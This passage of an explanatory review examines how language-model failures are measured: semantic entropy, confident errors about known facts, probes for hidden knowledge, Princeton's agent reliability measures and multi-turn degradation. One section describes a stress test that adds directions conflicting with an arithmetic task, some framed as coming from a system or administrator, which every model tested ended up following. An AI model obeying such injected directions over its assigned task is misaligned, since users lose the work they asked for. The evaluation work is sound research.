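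Simhi and colleagues also tried to correct 500 errors of each kind by adding an instruction to answer factually, whatever problems the text contained. This corrected between 9% and 51% of the errors about known facts, but at most 3.2% of the others. The two groups responded differently to the same instruction, though partly because the team had selected the first group from questions the models could answer under another prompt.

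### Semantic entropy

This test needs questions with known answers, but Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, developed a warning sign that needs only the model's own output. It is designed to detect what they call confabulations, claims that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that the answer changes with irrelevant details such as the random seed. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes gave the right answer, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, KRAS G12D.

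The method first samples several answers to the same question (ten in their experiments). It then groups the answers by meaning. Two answers go in the same group if each implies the other, which a second language model or a smaller specialised one can judge. "Paris" and "It's Paris" therefore count as one answer. The third step estimates the probability p of each group. The standard version adds up the probabilities that the model assigned to the answers in the group, while a simpler version, which *HalluScan* (2026) also uses, takes the group's share of the samples. The semantic entropy is then

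H = −Σ p log p

where the sum runs over the groups. Suppose that a model answers the sotorasib question ten times. In one case the answers scatter, with five for G12C, three for G12D and two for another protein, EGFR. In the other case all ten are G12D. With natural logarithms, the calculation is as follows.

| Meaning | p, scattered answers | −p log p | p, repeated answer | −p log p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
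| KRAS G12C (right) | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | 0 |
| KRAS G12D (wrong) | 0.3 | 0.36 | 1 | 0 |
| EGFR (wrong) | 0.2 | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Semantic entropy | | 1.03 | | 0 |

The method flags the scattered answers but passes the repeated wrong answer, which gets the same score as ten right answers would. Farquhar and colleagues deliberately set aside consistent errors, such as misconceptions learned from the training data, because they attribute them to a different mechanism. Farquhar told the University of Oxford (2024) that the most dangerous failures come when a system is "confident and systematic".

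Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy reached an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated over exact wordings. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The grouping step can separate answers that mean the same thing or merge answers that differ. In one case it separated "1998" from "1 October 1998", and the method flagged a correct answer about the launch of a television service. In a blog post, OATML (2024), the Oxford group behind the method, reports that the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as equivalent in answers about which of them encephalitis inflames.

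The share of errors the method misses varies widely by task. *From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) counted the wrong answers whose samples all fell into a single group, which forces the entropy to zero. These made up 39% of the wrong answers on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and 99% on a set of financial summaries. When all samples fell into one group, token probabilities still tended to show more uncertainty for wrong answers than for right ones on six of the seven datasets, so an evaluator with access to them could catch some of the errors. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) used a narrower criterion, identical output in all ten runs, and found that about 12% of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's hallucinations on one question set met it.

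*Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out that high semantic entropy indicates uncertainty but not its cause, which could be a gap in knowledge or a failure to retrieve something the model holds. In the scattered example, the model gave the right answer half the time. Simhi and colleagues would have put that question among the 5% they left out.

### Confident errors about known facts

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025) tested whether a low-entropy wrong answer shows that a model doesn't know the right one. This would follow if a model that knew the right answer gave it at least occasionally. They again selected facts that a model got right six times out of six, then asked about them with either the story about Bob or a friendly request for help with a school project. For each wrong answer, they measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability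 of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely tokens, and semantic entropy. They set the threshold for "certain" where it best separated right answers from wrong ones.

Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers were above the threshold. A larger model did not solve the problem, as Gemma-2-27B was about as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter version, or more so. Instruction tuning, the extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant, made it worse. The raw Mistral model assigned a probability of 0.5 or more to about 20% of its errors, while the tuned version assigned 0.9 or more to about 20% of its own. Filters that withhold uncertain answers therefore let many of these errors through.

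The team also compared the two prompts to check whether the confident errors were noise. Of the TriviaQA facts that Mistral got confidently wrong under at least one prompt, it got 28% confidently wrong under both, with certainty measured by token probability. Random sets of errors of the same size overlapped by 5%. Across all models and measures, the overlap was between 7% and 36%, always above chance. So some facts are especially prone to confident error, but most of these errors occurred under only one prompt.

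An evaluator who had used only the school-project prompt would have seen a stable, confident wrong answer and recorded a capability limit, even though the model would have answered the plain question correctly every time. Repeating the same prompt cannot show that such an error is a slip rather than a capability limit, because the wrong answer recurs each time. *HACK* (2025) therefore classifies hallucinations separately by knowledge and by certainty.

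The evidence comes from models of 7 to 27 billion parameters and from prompts that the team designed to provoke mistakes. It shows that confident errors about known facts occur, but not how common they are in ordinary use.

### Facts that a model almost never states

In those experiments, asking the plain question was enough to show that the model knew the fact. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues looked for facts that a model holds but rarely states in *Inside-Out* (2025). They asked three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had a language model mark them, and added the right answer to the list if it had not come up.

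They then ranked the candidates by several scores. Some used only the model's output probabilities, such as the probability of generating the candidate or of replying "True" when asked whether it is correct. Another came from a probe, a simple classifier they trained to tell right answers from wrong ones using the model's hidden states, the numbers the network computes before producing its output. Their measure of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs of one right and one wrong answer in which the right answer scores higher.

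One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus, but BMW has an engine with the same name, and Gemma generated "BMW" with a probability of 0.76. Two right candidates and four wrong ones make eight pairs of a right and a wrong answer. Generation probability ranked three of the pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. The "True" question ranked five correctly, and the probe ranked all eight correctly.

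On average, K was 40% higher with the probe than with the best score based on output probabilities, though the gap was 57% for Gemma and only 14% for Llama. For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model did not generate it in any of the 1,000 samples. The figure falls to 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the right answer a generation probability below 1%.

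An answer that never appears in a thousand runs may still have a nonzero probability. If its chance were 0.3% per run, it would be absent from all thousand about 5% of the time. But no practical test takes a thousand samples per question, and even one that did would have classed these facts as unknown. The hidden knowledge is also hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer that the probe scored highest raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the candidates.

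### Whether a probe detects knowledge

This result depends on what the probe has learned. A classifier trained on labelled examples may detect only that an answer is plausible, for instance because it is the kind of name that usually appears in that context, without any link to the fact. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) describes the "truth" found encoded in language models as agreement with the majority of training examples. *Not One Belief* (2026) warns that a probe can learn the task itself instead of revealing what the model represents, and that truthfulness signals transfer poorly between datasets.

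*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) measured how much plausibility contributes. A small Qwen model had to judge whether a conclusion followed from some premises. It answered yes in all 1,200 trials, so its accuracy was exactly 50%, while a probe on its hidden states got 89.8% of the same trials right. This gap is weaker evidence of concealed ability than it looks, because a probe given only the conclusion still recovered much of the signal. Negating a true sentence to make it false leaves traces in the sentence itself. Part of the signal did depend on the premises, so the hidden states also carried some information about the logic.

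A probe can also rely on features of the question. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the example of questions about events after a model's training data ends. The model gets nearly all of them wrong, so a probe can predict errors from the year alone. The paper counts a probe as evidence of internal knowledge only to the extent that it outperforms a classifier that uses features of the question, such as its date, topic and length.

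Gekhman and colleagues largely avoid this second problem because they compare candidate answers to the same question, so features of the question cannot favour one candidate over another. They also argue that ranking every candidate is a harder test than judging single statements, which a model could pass by registering its own uncertainty. The plausibility of the answer could still explain the result. Removing the question, or swapping in a different one, would show how far the probe favours the right answer regardless of the question. The 9% figure also depends on how many distinct wrong answers were in the ranking. A random ranking puts a single right answer first one time in six when there are five wrong ones, but only about one time in a hundred when there are a hundred.

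### Missing facts and facts not recalled

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) did not use probes in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, so they could test commercial models whose hidden states outsiders cannot inspect. They asked 13 models ten questions about each of 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and collected eight answers per question from each model, with and without step-by-step thinking.

To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original passage up to the word before the answer and asked it to continue, or replaced the last sentence with a question. A fact counted as encoded if the model, without thinking first, answered correctly more than half the time on either task. It counted as known if the model answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time without the passage. Two questions followed the direction of the text (where did Oasis play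 their first show?) and two reversed it (which band first played there?).

The strongest models, Gemini-3-Pro and GPT-5, had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts. They failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without thinking, and 11% to 12% with thinking. In the smaller Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not encoded fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters to 23% at 27 billion, while recall failures made up a larger share of the errors.

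Gemini-3-Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages and 99.5% of those from the most-visited, but it recalled only 63.3% of the encoded facts in the first group, compared with 84.6% in the second. Most models also did worse on reverse questions than on direct ones, but no worse when they could choose from four options. Random guessing would get more than half of eight such questions right only about 3% of the time. Rephrasing alone made no significant difference, so the errors that Simhi and colleagues induced probably came more from the surrounding story or false examples than from the change in wording.

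Thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the encoded facts that the thinking-optimised models could not recall directly, but at most 20% of the facts they had not encoded. Calderon and colleagues also found that thinking made these models' answers more consistent, which is evidence against the explanation that it only adds variety and so more chances to guess correctly.

These results make ignorance a much weaker default explanation for a strong model's factual errors. In 2024, ignorance seemed to account for most errors in small models, and by 2026 recall failures made up more than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors. The two findings are not directly comparable, because Simhi and colleagues counted a fact as unknown if none of six plain answers gave it, and Calderon and colleagues would class some of those facts as encoded but not recalled. Calderon and colleagues also offer a simpler account of hidden knowledge,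 in which a fact is available in some contexts but not others, so the right prompt might bring it out without a probe.

Their own test has a weakness similar to that of probes, because a passage of about a hundred words may help a capable model guess the answer. To limit this, the team chose facts that are hard to guess and excluded thinking. The 1-billion-parameter model failed on 85% of the facts, which shows that the passage alone does not reveal the answer, though a stronger model could infer more from it. Wikipedia is also a favourable source, since developers are likely to train on it heavily. A hospital's internal guidelines or last month's news may well be missing from the training data altogether.

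Whether an unrecalled fact is a capability limit depends on what counts as a fair chance to recall it. If the model recalls the fact when allowed to think, the limit applies only when it runs without thinking, and a developer can remove it by using more computation. The remaining 11% to 12% are harder to classify. The model can complete the original sentence when given the surrounding passage, but cannot reliably answer all four ordinary questions about the fact. A user who could supply that passage would seldom need to ask.

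## Repeated and reworded tasks: the Princeton reliability measures

Failures are harder to explain in agents, because one task can take dozens of actions and a mistake in any of them can spoil the result. In τ-bench, the customer-service test for which Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k, the agent works for an airline or an online shop. It helps a simulated customer who wants, say, an earlier flight, and it must follow policy rules while using tools to read and change a database. GPT-4o's pass^8 on the retail tasks was less than half its single-run score, so a single-run score can hide a lot of inconsistency. But a low pass^k, like a low average, can result from either inability or inconsistency. Pass^8 is zero for an agent that never completes a task and about 0.4% for one that completes every task half the time.

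Researchers at Princeton University tried to separate these two cases in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They defined twelve measures, applied them to 15 models, and concluded that two years of rapid gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

### How the measures work

The team took its four headings from safety-critical fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Consistency is how similarly an agent behaves when it repeats a task, and robustness is how well its accuracy holds up when conditions change. Predictability compares the agent's stated confidence with its results. Safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm follows. Consistency and robustness are the most relevant to why an agent failed.

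If an agent succeeds on a share p of its runs at a task, its outcome consistency on that task is (2p − 1)², and the evaluator averages this over all tasks. The formula rescales the within-question variance, p(1 − p), which is largest, at 0.25, when p is one half. Dividing it by 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1 gives

1 − 4p(1 − p) = (2p − 1)²

A task on which the agent always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task on which it succeeds half the time scores 0. If the average score is C, two runs of the same task end the same way with probability (1 + C)/2, so an average of 0.5 means that they agree three quarters of the time.

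The team credits four readers with spotting a mistake in this calculation in an earlier version of the paper. Lassiter and Bent's survey, *Defining AI Agents* (2026), attributes a different formula to the team, probably the old one, which divides the variance by p(1 − p) instead of 0.25. That formula could not have measured degrees of consistency. Over five runs, the sample variance is always 1.25 times p(1 − p), so every task with mixed results scores about −0.25, whether the agent succeeded once or three times.

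Two agents can also reach the same result by different routes, so the team compares their actions using two measures of trajectory consistency. The first compares how often each type of action occurs in each pair of runs. The second is the number of actions that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn one sequence into the other, divided by the length of the longer sequence. Suppose a coding agent searches, reads, edits and tests in one run, and reads, searches, edits and tests in the next. Each type of action occurs equally often in both runs, so the first measure is 1. Turning one sequence into the other takes two replacements in a sequence of four actions, so the second is 0.5.

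Trajectories can help explain repeated failures. An agent that fails five times along the same path is probably repeating one error, while five different failing paths suggest that it tried different approaches without finding one that worked. The published measures combine successful and failed runs, so an evaluator has to calculate them for the failures alone to make this distinction. Resource consistency, the remaining measure in this group, measures variation in cost, time and number of calls between runs.

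The three robustness measures share one formula:

robustness = min(accuracy under changed conditions / accuracy under normal conditions, 1)

To test fault robustness, the team made tools fail at random, for example with time-outs or server errors. To test environment robustness, it changed the format of the data but not its content. For example, a departure time of 14:00:00 became 2:00 PM, and a field called flight_number became flightNumber. To test prompt robustness, it had GPT-4o reword each task five times in the style of a hurried user, with typos, abbreviations and sentence fragments.

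### Results by measure

The models came from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and were released between March 2024 and May 2026. They attempted 165 tasks from GAIA, a test of general assistants that requires web browsing, file handling and several steps of reasoning, and 26 of τ-bench's 50 airline tasks. The team left out the other 24 airline tasks because Cuadron and colleagues had found errors in them, such as wrong answer keys and ambiguous instructions. Each agent ran every task five times.

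| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Outcome consistency | Low for all models, with no dependable improvement across both tests |
| Trajectory consistency | Similar types of action from run to run, in varying order |
| Resource consistency | Costs and computing effort vary widely, especially on GAIA |
| Fault and environment robustness | Near the maximum for most models |
| Prompt robustness | Large differences between models, with bigger losses on GAIA |
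| Calibration | Clearly better in recent models |
| Discrimination | Better on τ-bench, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Safety | Fewer violations in recent models, with wrong charges and refunds the most common |

Calibration is good when an agent's confidence matches its success rate, for example when it succeeds on 80% of the tasks for which it reports 80% confidence. Discrimination is good when the agent reports more confidence on its successes than on its failures. An agent that always reports 70% confidence and succeeds 70% of the time has good calibration but no discrimination, so its confidence can't be used to tell which tasks it is more likely to fail. The team also used the Brier score, which combines the two.

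The low outcome consistency is more surprising given that the team set the temperature to zero wherever it could. The remaining variation comes from sources such as rounding in parallel computation and changes in server load, which can change the model's choice between two almost equally likely words and lead the agent to act differently. Reasoning models don't let users set a temperature, so they ran with their usual randomness. A difference in consistency between the two kinds of model could therefore come from the models themselves or from the temperature setting. The tests also add variation, through τ-bench's simulated customer and web pages that can change between GAIA runs.

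The Princeton team describes its robustness results as counterintuitive because models handled technical failures well but had trouble when tasks were reworded. The fault test may have been too mild to support that contrast. The team injected a fault into 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode the test software then retries the call up to three times before returning anything to the agent, with success probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. All three retries fail with probability 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or 0.105. If the experiments ran as the pseudocode describes, only about 2% of calls returned a fault to the agent, and a run of ten calls had about a 19% chance of containing at least one. A score near the maximum would then mainly reflect how rare the faults were.

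Outcome consistency supports the claim that reliability lags behind accuracy better than the overall reliability score does. The overall score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and leaves out safety because an average could hide rare disasters. It rose moderately over time on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. But fault and environment robustness make up two ninths of the score, and most models had little room to improve on them. Outcome consistency had plenty of room to improve and did not do so dependably.

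When the team removed the broken τ-bench tasks, accuracy rose for all agents and predictability improved for almost all. Predictability improved because wrong answer keys had made agents look overconfident when they solved a task and reported high confidence. Consistency did not reliably improve, which fits the formula, because a wrong key can make an agent fail on every run, and five failures out of five count as perfect consistency.

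### How far the measures depend on accuracy

The paper describes its measures as independent of raw accuracy. Two agents with the same accuracy can indeed have very different outcome consistency, but accuracy still limits the values that consistency can take. The table compares five imaginary agents. The last column gives the average result an evaluator would get from five runs per task.

| Agent | Accuracy | pass^5 | True outcome consistency | Expected from five runs |
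|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fails | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 0.5 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Succeeds 60% of the time on every task | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.23 |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.71 |

An agent that fails every task gets a perfect outcome consistency score. More generally, an agent with average accuracy a cannot have a true outcome consistency below (2a − 1)². This minimum is 0.64 at 10% accuracy, zero at 50%, and 0.64 at 90%. An agent that improves from 10% to 50% can therefore become less consistent only because it now sometimes succeeds at tasks it used to fail every time. This could explain part of the apparent lag on hard tests.

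Two of the team's findings may reflect the same effect, which is that an agent counts as consistent on tasks it always fails as well as on tasks it always solves. First, smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team attributes this to larger models having more ways to solve a task, but small models could also score well by failing the same tasks every time. Second, consistency on GAIA mostly rose or fell steadily with difficulty, though one might expect medium tasks to be the most variable. A weak agent that sometimes solves easy tasks and never solves hard ones would be more consistent on the hard ones, while a strong agent that always solves easy tasks and sometimes solves hard ones would be less consistent on the hard ones. The team itself suggests that the models that were more consistent on harder tasks failed consistently because their accuracy was low.

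The last column of the table shows a separate problem. Five runs can't produce a success rate of exactly one half, so even an agent that succeeds by the flip of a coin never scores zero on a task. It gets two or three successes 62.5% of the time, which scores 0.04. It gets one or four 31.25% of the time, which scores 0.36, and none or five 6.25% of the time, which scores 1. The average is 0.2. With K runs per task, the expected score is

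C + (1 − C)/K

where C is the true value. An evaluator can undo the inflation by multiplying the measured score by K, subtracting 1, and dividing by K − 1. With five runs, a measured 0.6 becomes 0.5. The correction would not change the order of the Princeton results, because every agent had five runs, but it matters when someone compares them with a study that used three or twenty.

Capping the robustness ratio at 1 discards useful evidence. If rewording raises an agent's accuracy from 50% to 60%, the ratio is 1.2 but the reported score is 1. Passing a reworded task after failing the original is among the best evidence that the original failure was not a capability limit. A ratio of averages also hides changes in which tasks the agent solves. If an agent solves only the first five of ten tasks in the original wording and only the last five in the new wording, it gets a perfect score although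 every result has changed.

Clamping also makes noise look like fragility, because it counts chance losses but ignores chance gains. An agent with a 60% chance of success on every run, however the task is worded, would have an average robustness score of about 0.96 over 26 tasks with five runs in each condition.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* acknowledges some of these limits. It says that the choice of measures is subjective, that its way of separating reliability from capability is one of several and may not suit every setting, and that a temperature of zero may make agents look more reliable than they would be in use. The team also responds to the objection that a capable enough model would be reliable anyway. They argue that this is true only at perfect accuracy, and that an agent with a fixed set of failures is easier to debug than one whose failures vary.

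That reply concerns agents with equal accuracy. To compare agents with different accuracy, an evaluator can report how many tasks each agent passed on all five runs, on some of them, or on none. The tasks with mixed results are the clearest candidates for behavioural instability. For tasks failed every time, the evaluator has to change something between runs, and one option is to reword the instructions without changing the task.

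This last condition is easy to violate. In the paper's example, the original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. One rewording mentions France and asks for the population of Paris, so the agent no longer has to work out the country or the capital. This makes the task easier, and clamping the ratio would hide any resulting gain in overall accuracy.

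### Whether the scorer causes the swings

Researchers had found language models sensitive to wording well before they tested agents. Sclar and colleagues (2023), as cited in Golsefid's *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026), reported that changing only the prompt format could move accuracy on a single task by up to 76 percentage points. Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, attributed much of this variation to rigid scorers. For example, a scorer that accepts only a number in square brackets will reject "option 3". If one prompt format leads the model to use brackets more often than another, its measured accuracy will change even if it chooses the same answers. Re-grading the Qwen and DeepSeek outputs showed that a scorer's rules can even reverse a ranking.

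The same objection suggests another explanation for the Princeton results. Rewording the tasks lowered several models' accuracy considerably on GAIA, but most frontier models lost little on τ-bench. This difference may come from the scoring. GAIA's scorer requires an exact match with the reference answer, apart from some allowance for formatting, while τ-bench's scorer mainly checks the database, so the wording of the agent's reply matters much less. The Princeton team instead attributes the difference to the agents' freedom of action. An agent that misreads a τ-bench task still has only a few valid actions to choose from, whereas one that misreads a GAIA task may start an entirely different web search. Both explanations fit the results, and re-grading the GAIA answers with a more tolerant scorer would help to distinguish them.

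Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, studied how sensitive models are to wording when they answer multiple-choice questions in a role, such as a biologist or a religious person. They tested five small open models on about 5,000 questions with 41 personas, including a no-persona control. They tested each persona in 48 settings, combining four ways of stating the role, four ways of asking the question and three temperatures. They then calculated the average difference in accuracy between two settings and the share of questions that a model got right in at least one setting but not in all 48.

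| Model | Average accuracy | Average difference between two settings | Questions right in some settings but not all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 35.1% | 3.7 points | 99.96% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.3% | 3.0 points | 78.3% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 43.7% | 6.6 points | 98.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.8% | 1.0 point | 57.7% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 73.7% | 1.6 points | 52.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's accuracy differed by only one point between settings, yet the model got more than half of these questions wrong in at least one setting. A ratio of averages hides this kind of change. But the last column exaggerates the instability, because the model has to get a question right in all 48 settings. A model that got a question right 98.5% of the time in each setting would succeed in all 48 only about 48% of the time. Lucky guesses inflate the last column's figure further.

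How the question was asked affected the results more than the temperature did. This does not show that the models are sensitive to wording alone, because the formats also differed in how much room they gave the model to reason. Two of the four asked only for the answer, and the other two asked for an explanation first.

Mathematics and common-sense questions were the least stable, and history and cultural questions the most stable, although the required answer format was the same for all subjects. This suggests that the instability didn't come only from how the scorer treated wrongly formatted answers, which should have affected all subjects similarly. Guerra-Solano and Li also found no link between instability and the questions' length, style or number of options. The comparison between subjects is indirect evidence, because subjects also differ in difficulty and in how much explanation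 they call for.

Unstable settings can also mislead evaluators about ability. Guerra-Solano and Li found that the personas with the best and worst accuracy differed between a stable setting and an unstable one. An evaluator who used only one setting could conclude that playing a certain role makes a model less capable, when a slightly different prompt would have produced a different ranking.

### Harmless rewording and conflicting instructions

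Golsefid used a more lenient scorer and checked the rewordings before using them. She started with 100 grade-school arithmetic problems and had a language model produce altered versions of seven kinds, at five levels of severity. Six kinds left the right answer unchanged. The seventh made the problem impossible to answer, and the model being tested was supposed to say so. Automatic checks, some done by language models, tested whether the numbers and the meaning were preserved, among other things. Of 5,673 versions, 4,473 passed. To score an answer, a program looked for a number in either of two formats and otherwise took the last number in the text.

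She tested four models, none of them at the frontier when the study appeared in August 2026. For each kind of change, she looked for a collapse point, the lowest severity at which accuracy fell below 80% of the model's accuracy on the original problems. The table shows the scores for the six kinds of change that preserve the answer, with collapse points in brackets. Except in the first row, each score is the share of right answers, weighted by how much of the text had changed.

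| Change to the problem | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.980 | 0.943 | 0.893 | 0.723 |
| Paraphrase | 0.965 | 0.917 | 0.867 | 0.685 |
| Formatting | 0.985 | 0.946 | 0.812 | 0.732 |
| Typing errors | 0.989 | 0.935 | 0.853 | 0.472 (2) |
| Irrelevant sentences | 0.966 | 0.947 | 0.683 (1) | 0.729 |
| Extra background text | 0.990 | 0.934 | 0.648 (3) | 0.776 |
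| Conflicting instructions | 0.871 (5) | 0.740 (5) | 0.692 (2) | 0.561 (4) |

No model collapsed under paraphrase or changes of format, even at the highest level. This fits the view that rigid scoring inflated the early swings but does not prove it, because the models are newer than those in the early studies, the problems are easy, and Golsefid did not also score the same answers with a strict program. Her tolerant scorer can also make mistakes. If a model ends with "18 dollars for 3 days" and uses neither of the two formats, the scorer records the answer as 3.

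Phi-4-mini scored slightly higher with extra background text than on the original problems. With a clamped ratio, this gain would have appeared as 1. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the lowest level of irrelevant sentences. A collapse point is the first level at which accuracy drops below the threshold, even if accuracy recovers at the next level. Golsefid ran each altered problem only once per model, and each level of a given kind of alteration had on average about 80 to 160 problems, so a model close to the threshold could cross it by chance.

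Every model collapsed when Golsefid left the arithmetic problem unchanged but added directions that contradicted the task. At the first level, the directions were mild suggestions with words such as "perhaps". At the second, they were hints at a wrong operation, and at the third, explicit orders to ignore something. At the highest levels, they were presented as coming from the system or an administrator. GPT-4o mini collapsed at the second level, Phi-4-mini at the fourth, and the other two models at the fifth.

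The models solved most of the same problems without the added text, so these failures are not evidence of a capability limit in arithmetic. Behavioural instability does not describe them well either, since a model that follows an administrator's order may be doing what it was trained to do. Golsefid counts the original task as the right one to follow, but a developer who expects the model to obey such orders would score the same output differently. Part of the disagreement is therefore about the test's instructions.

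The unanswerable problems show a similar difficulty. When a problem lacked essential information, the models recognised this in 92% to 95% of cases. When it rested on an impossible premise, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini recognised this in only 7% to 8% of cases, and in most of the others they did the arithmetic and returned a number. Phi-4-mini, the weakest at arithmetic, recognised the impossible premise in 47%. Every model received a prompt to give a final numerical answer, which may have encouraged them to supply one, but this can't be the whole explanation because they readily refused under the same prompt when information was missing.

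An evaluator could test both kinds of failure by applying Firestone's procedure to the prompt. For the conflicting instructions, the evaluator would state clearly which instruction takes priority. For the impossible premises, the evaluator would explicitly allow the model to reply that the problem has no answer. If the model still failed, that would be stronger evidence of a capability limit, though the limit would be in ranking instructions or checking premises, and the model's arithmetic could be sound.

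## The same task spread over a conversation

Even a reworded task normally reaches the model in a single message, but people who use chatbots often begin with an incomplete request and add details as they go. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, which the machine-learning conference ICLR (2026) named one of its Outstanding Papers, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) gave 15 models the same information either all at once or in pieces. All 15 did much worse when it came in pieces. The researchers concluded that the models became far less reliable and only slightly less able. The fall in accuracy is well supported, but the claim that it mostly reflects lower reliability is weaker, because it depends on two measures that work poorly for tasks a model can only pass or fail.

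### Three ways to ask one question

In one of the problems, Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the solver must work out how long he needs to have 60. Eight melt every hour, so he gains 12 an hour and needs five hours. The team split the problem into five pieces, which they call shards. The first is the question of how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. The other four each add one fact: the fight is with his sister, he can make 20 snowballs an hour, he wants 60, and 2 melt every 15 minutes.

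In the FULL condition, the model received the original problem in one message. In CONCAT, it received all five shards as a list in one message. In SHARDED, it received the opening question and then at most one more shard per message. A model that answers before it is told about the melting will probably say three hours and then have to correct itself.

If a model passes FULL but fails CONCAT, the rewriting is probably the cause, since it may have lost information or made the problem harder to understand. If it passes both, it can do the arithmetic and the shards contain everything it needs. A failure in SHARDED must then come from the conversation.

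GPT-4o-mini played the simulated user, choosing which shard to reveal next and rephrasing it to fit the conversation, so the wording in SHARDED also differed somewhat from the wording in CONCAT. The team inspected 200 conversations and found that simulation errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of them. The design also favoured the models in SHARDED, because a conversation ended successfully as soon as the model gave a right answer. This let a model make several attempts, whereas it had only one in FULL and CONCAT.

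The experiment used 600 instructions from six kinds of task. Each model attempted each instruction ten times per condition at a temperature of 1, which produced more than 200,000 conversations in total. Responses were limited to 1,000 tokens, or 10,000 for the two reasoning models. The team reports that models did not often exceed the limit, so cut-off answers probably explain little of the result.

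### How much the models lost

On average, the models scored 4.9% lower in CONCAT than in FULL, and 39% lower in SHARDED than in FULL. The table shows the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the two most able models in the study.

| Task | Scoring | FULL | CONCAT | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | Pass or fail | 97.4 | 95.7 | 68.1 |
| Database queries | Pass or fail | 97.3 | 94.9 | 43.8 |
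| Calls to software tools | Pass or fail | 97.8 | 98.1 | 36.3 |
| Arithmetic word problems | Pass or fail | 90.2 | 89.3 | 64.3 |
| Captions for tables | 0 to 100 | 54.8 | 56.9 | 46.2 |
| Summaries with citations | 0 to 100 | 31.2 | 31.8 | 24.9 |

The good results in CONCAT are partly due to selection. While preparing the instructions, the team discarded any whose average CONCAT score was below 80% of its FULL score. That is a sensible precaution for a control condition, but it means the 95.1% does not measure how well models cope with rewording in general.

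Stronger models did not keep more of their performance than weaker ones. Every model kept between about 50% and 66% of its FULL performance, and the reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, lost about as much as the others. When the team divided 31 instructions into two to eight shards, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini became much less reliable with just two shards sent in two messages, and more shards made little further difference.

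However, the number of messages alone does not explain the drop. The team also had these two models translate German documents into English, with two new sentences in each message, and the models' scores did not fall. A model can translate each pair of sentences without knowing what comes next, whereas a new fact about snowballs changes the whole answer.

The team also tried restating everything the user had said in one last message. On the four pass/fail tasks, this raised GPT-4o's average from 59.1 to 76.6, compared with 90.9 in CONCAT. The final message contained essentially the same information as CONCAT, so most of the remaining 14-point gap probably comes from the earlier conversation, which was still in the model's context. The team therefore advises users to collect their requirements in one message and send it in a new conversation.

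Whether such a failure counts as a capability limit depends on the task the evaluator has in mind. A model that passes CONCAT can solve the snowball problem. But if the task is to help someone who explains a problem bit by bit, a model that fails on every SHARDED run may well have a capability limit.

### Aptitude and unreliability

To find out whether the models had become less able or less steady, the team calculated two quantities from the ten scores for each instruction, with a pass counting as 100 and a failure as 0:

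aptitude = 90th percentile of the scores

unreliability = 90th percentile − 10th percentile

Aptitude estimates how well the model does on its best runs, and unreliability estimates the gap between its best and worst runs. From FULL to SHARDED, aptitude fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. In SHARDED, the gap between the best and worst runs of the same instruction averaged about 50 points.

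A natural remedy would be to remove the randomness from the model's word choices. The team tried this on 40 instructions from the pass/fail tasks, with 20 runs per condition. The table shows unreliability with the tested model set to temperatures of 1 and 0.

| Condition | GPT-4o-mini at 1 | GPT-4o-mini at 0 | GPT-4o at 1 | GPT-4o at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 16.0 | 6.8 | 17.8 | 2.8 |
| CONCAT | 20.2 | 9.5 | 20.2 | 5.8 |
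| SHARDED, simulated user at 1 | 49.8 | 51.0 | 41.0 | 31.8 |
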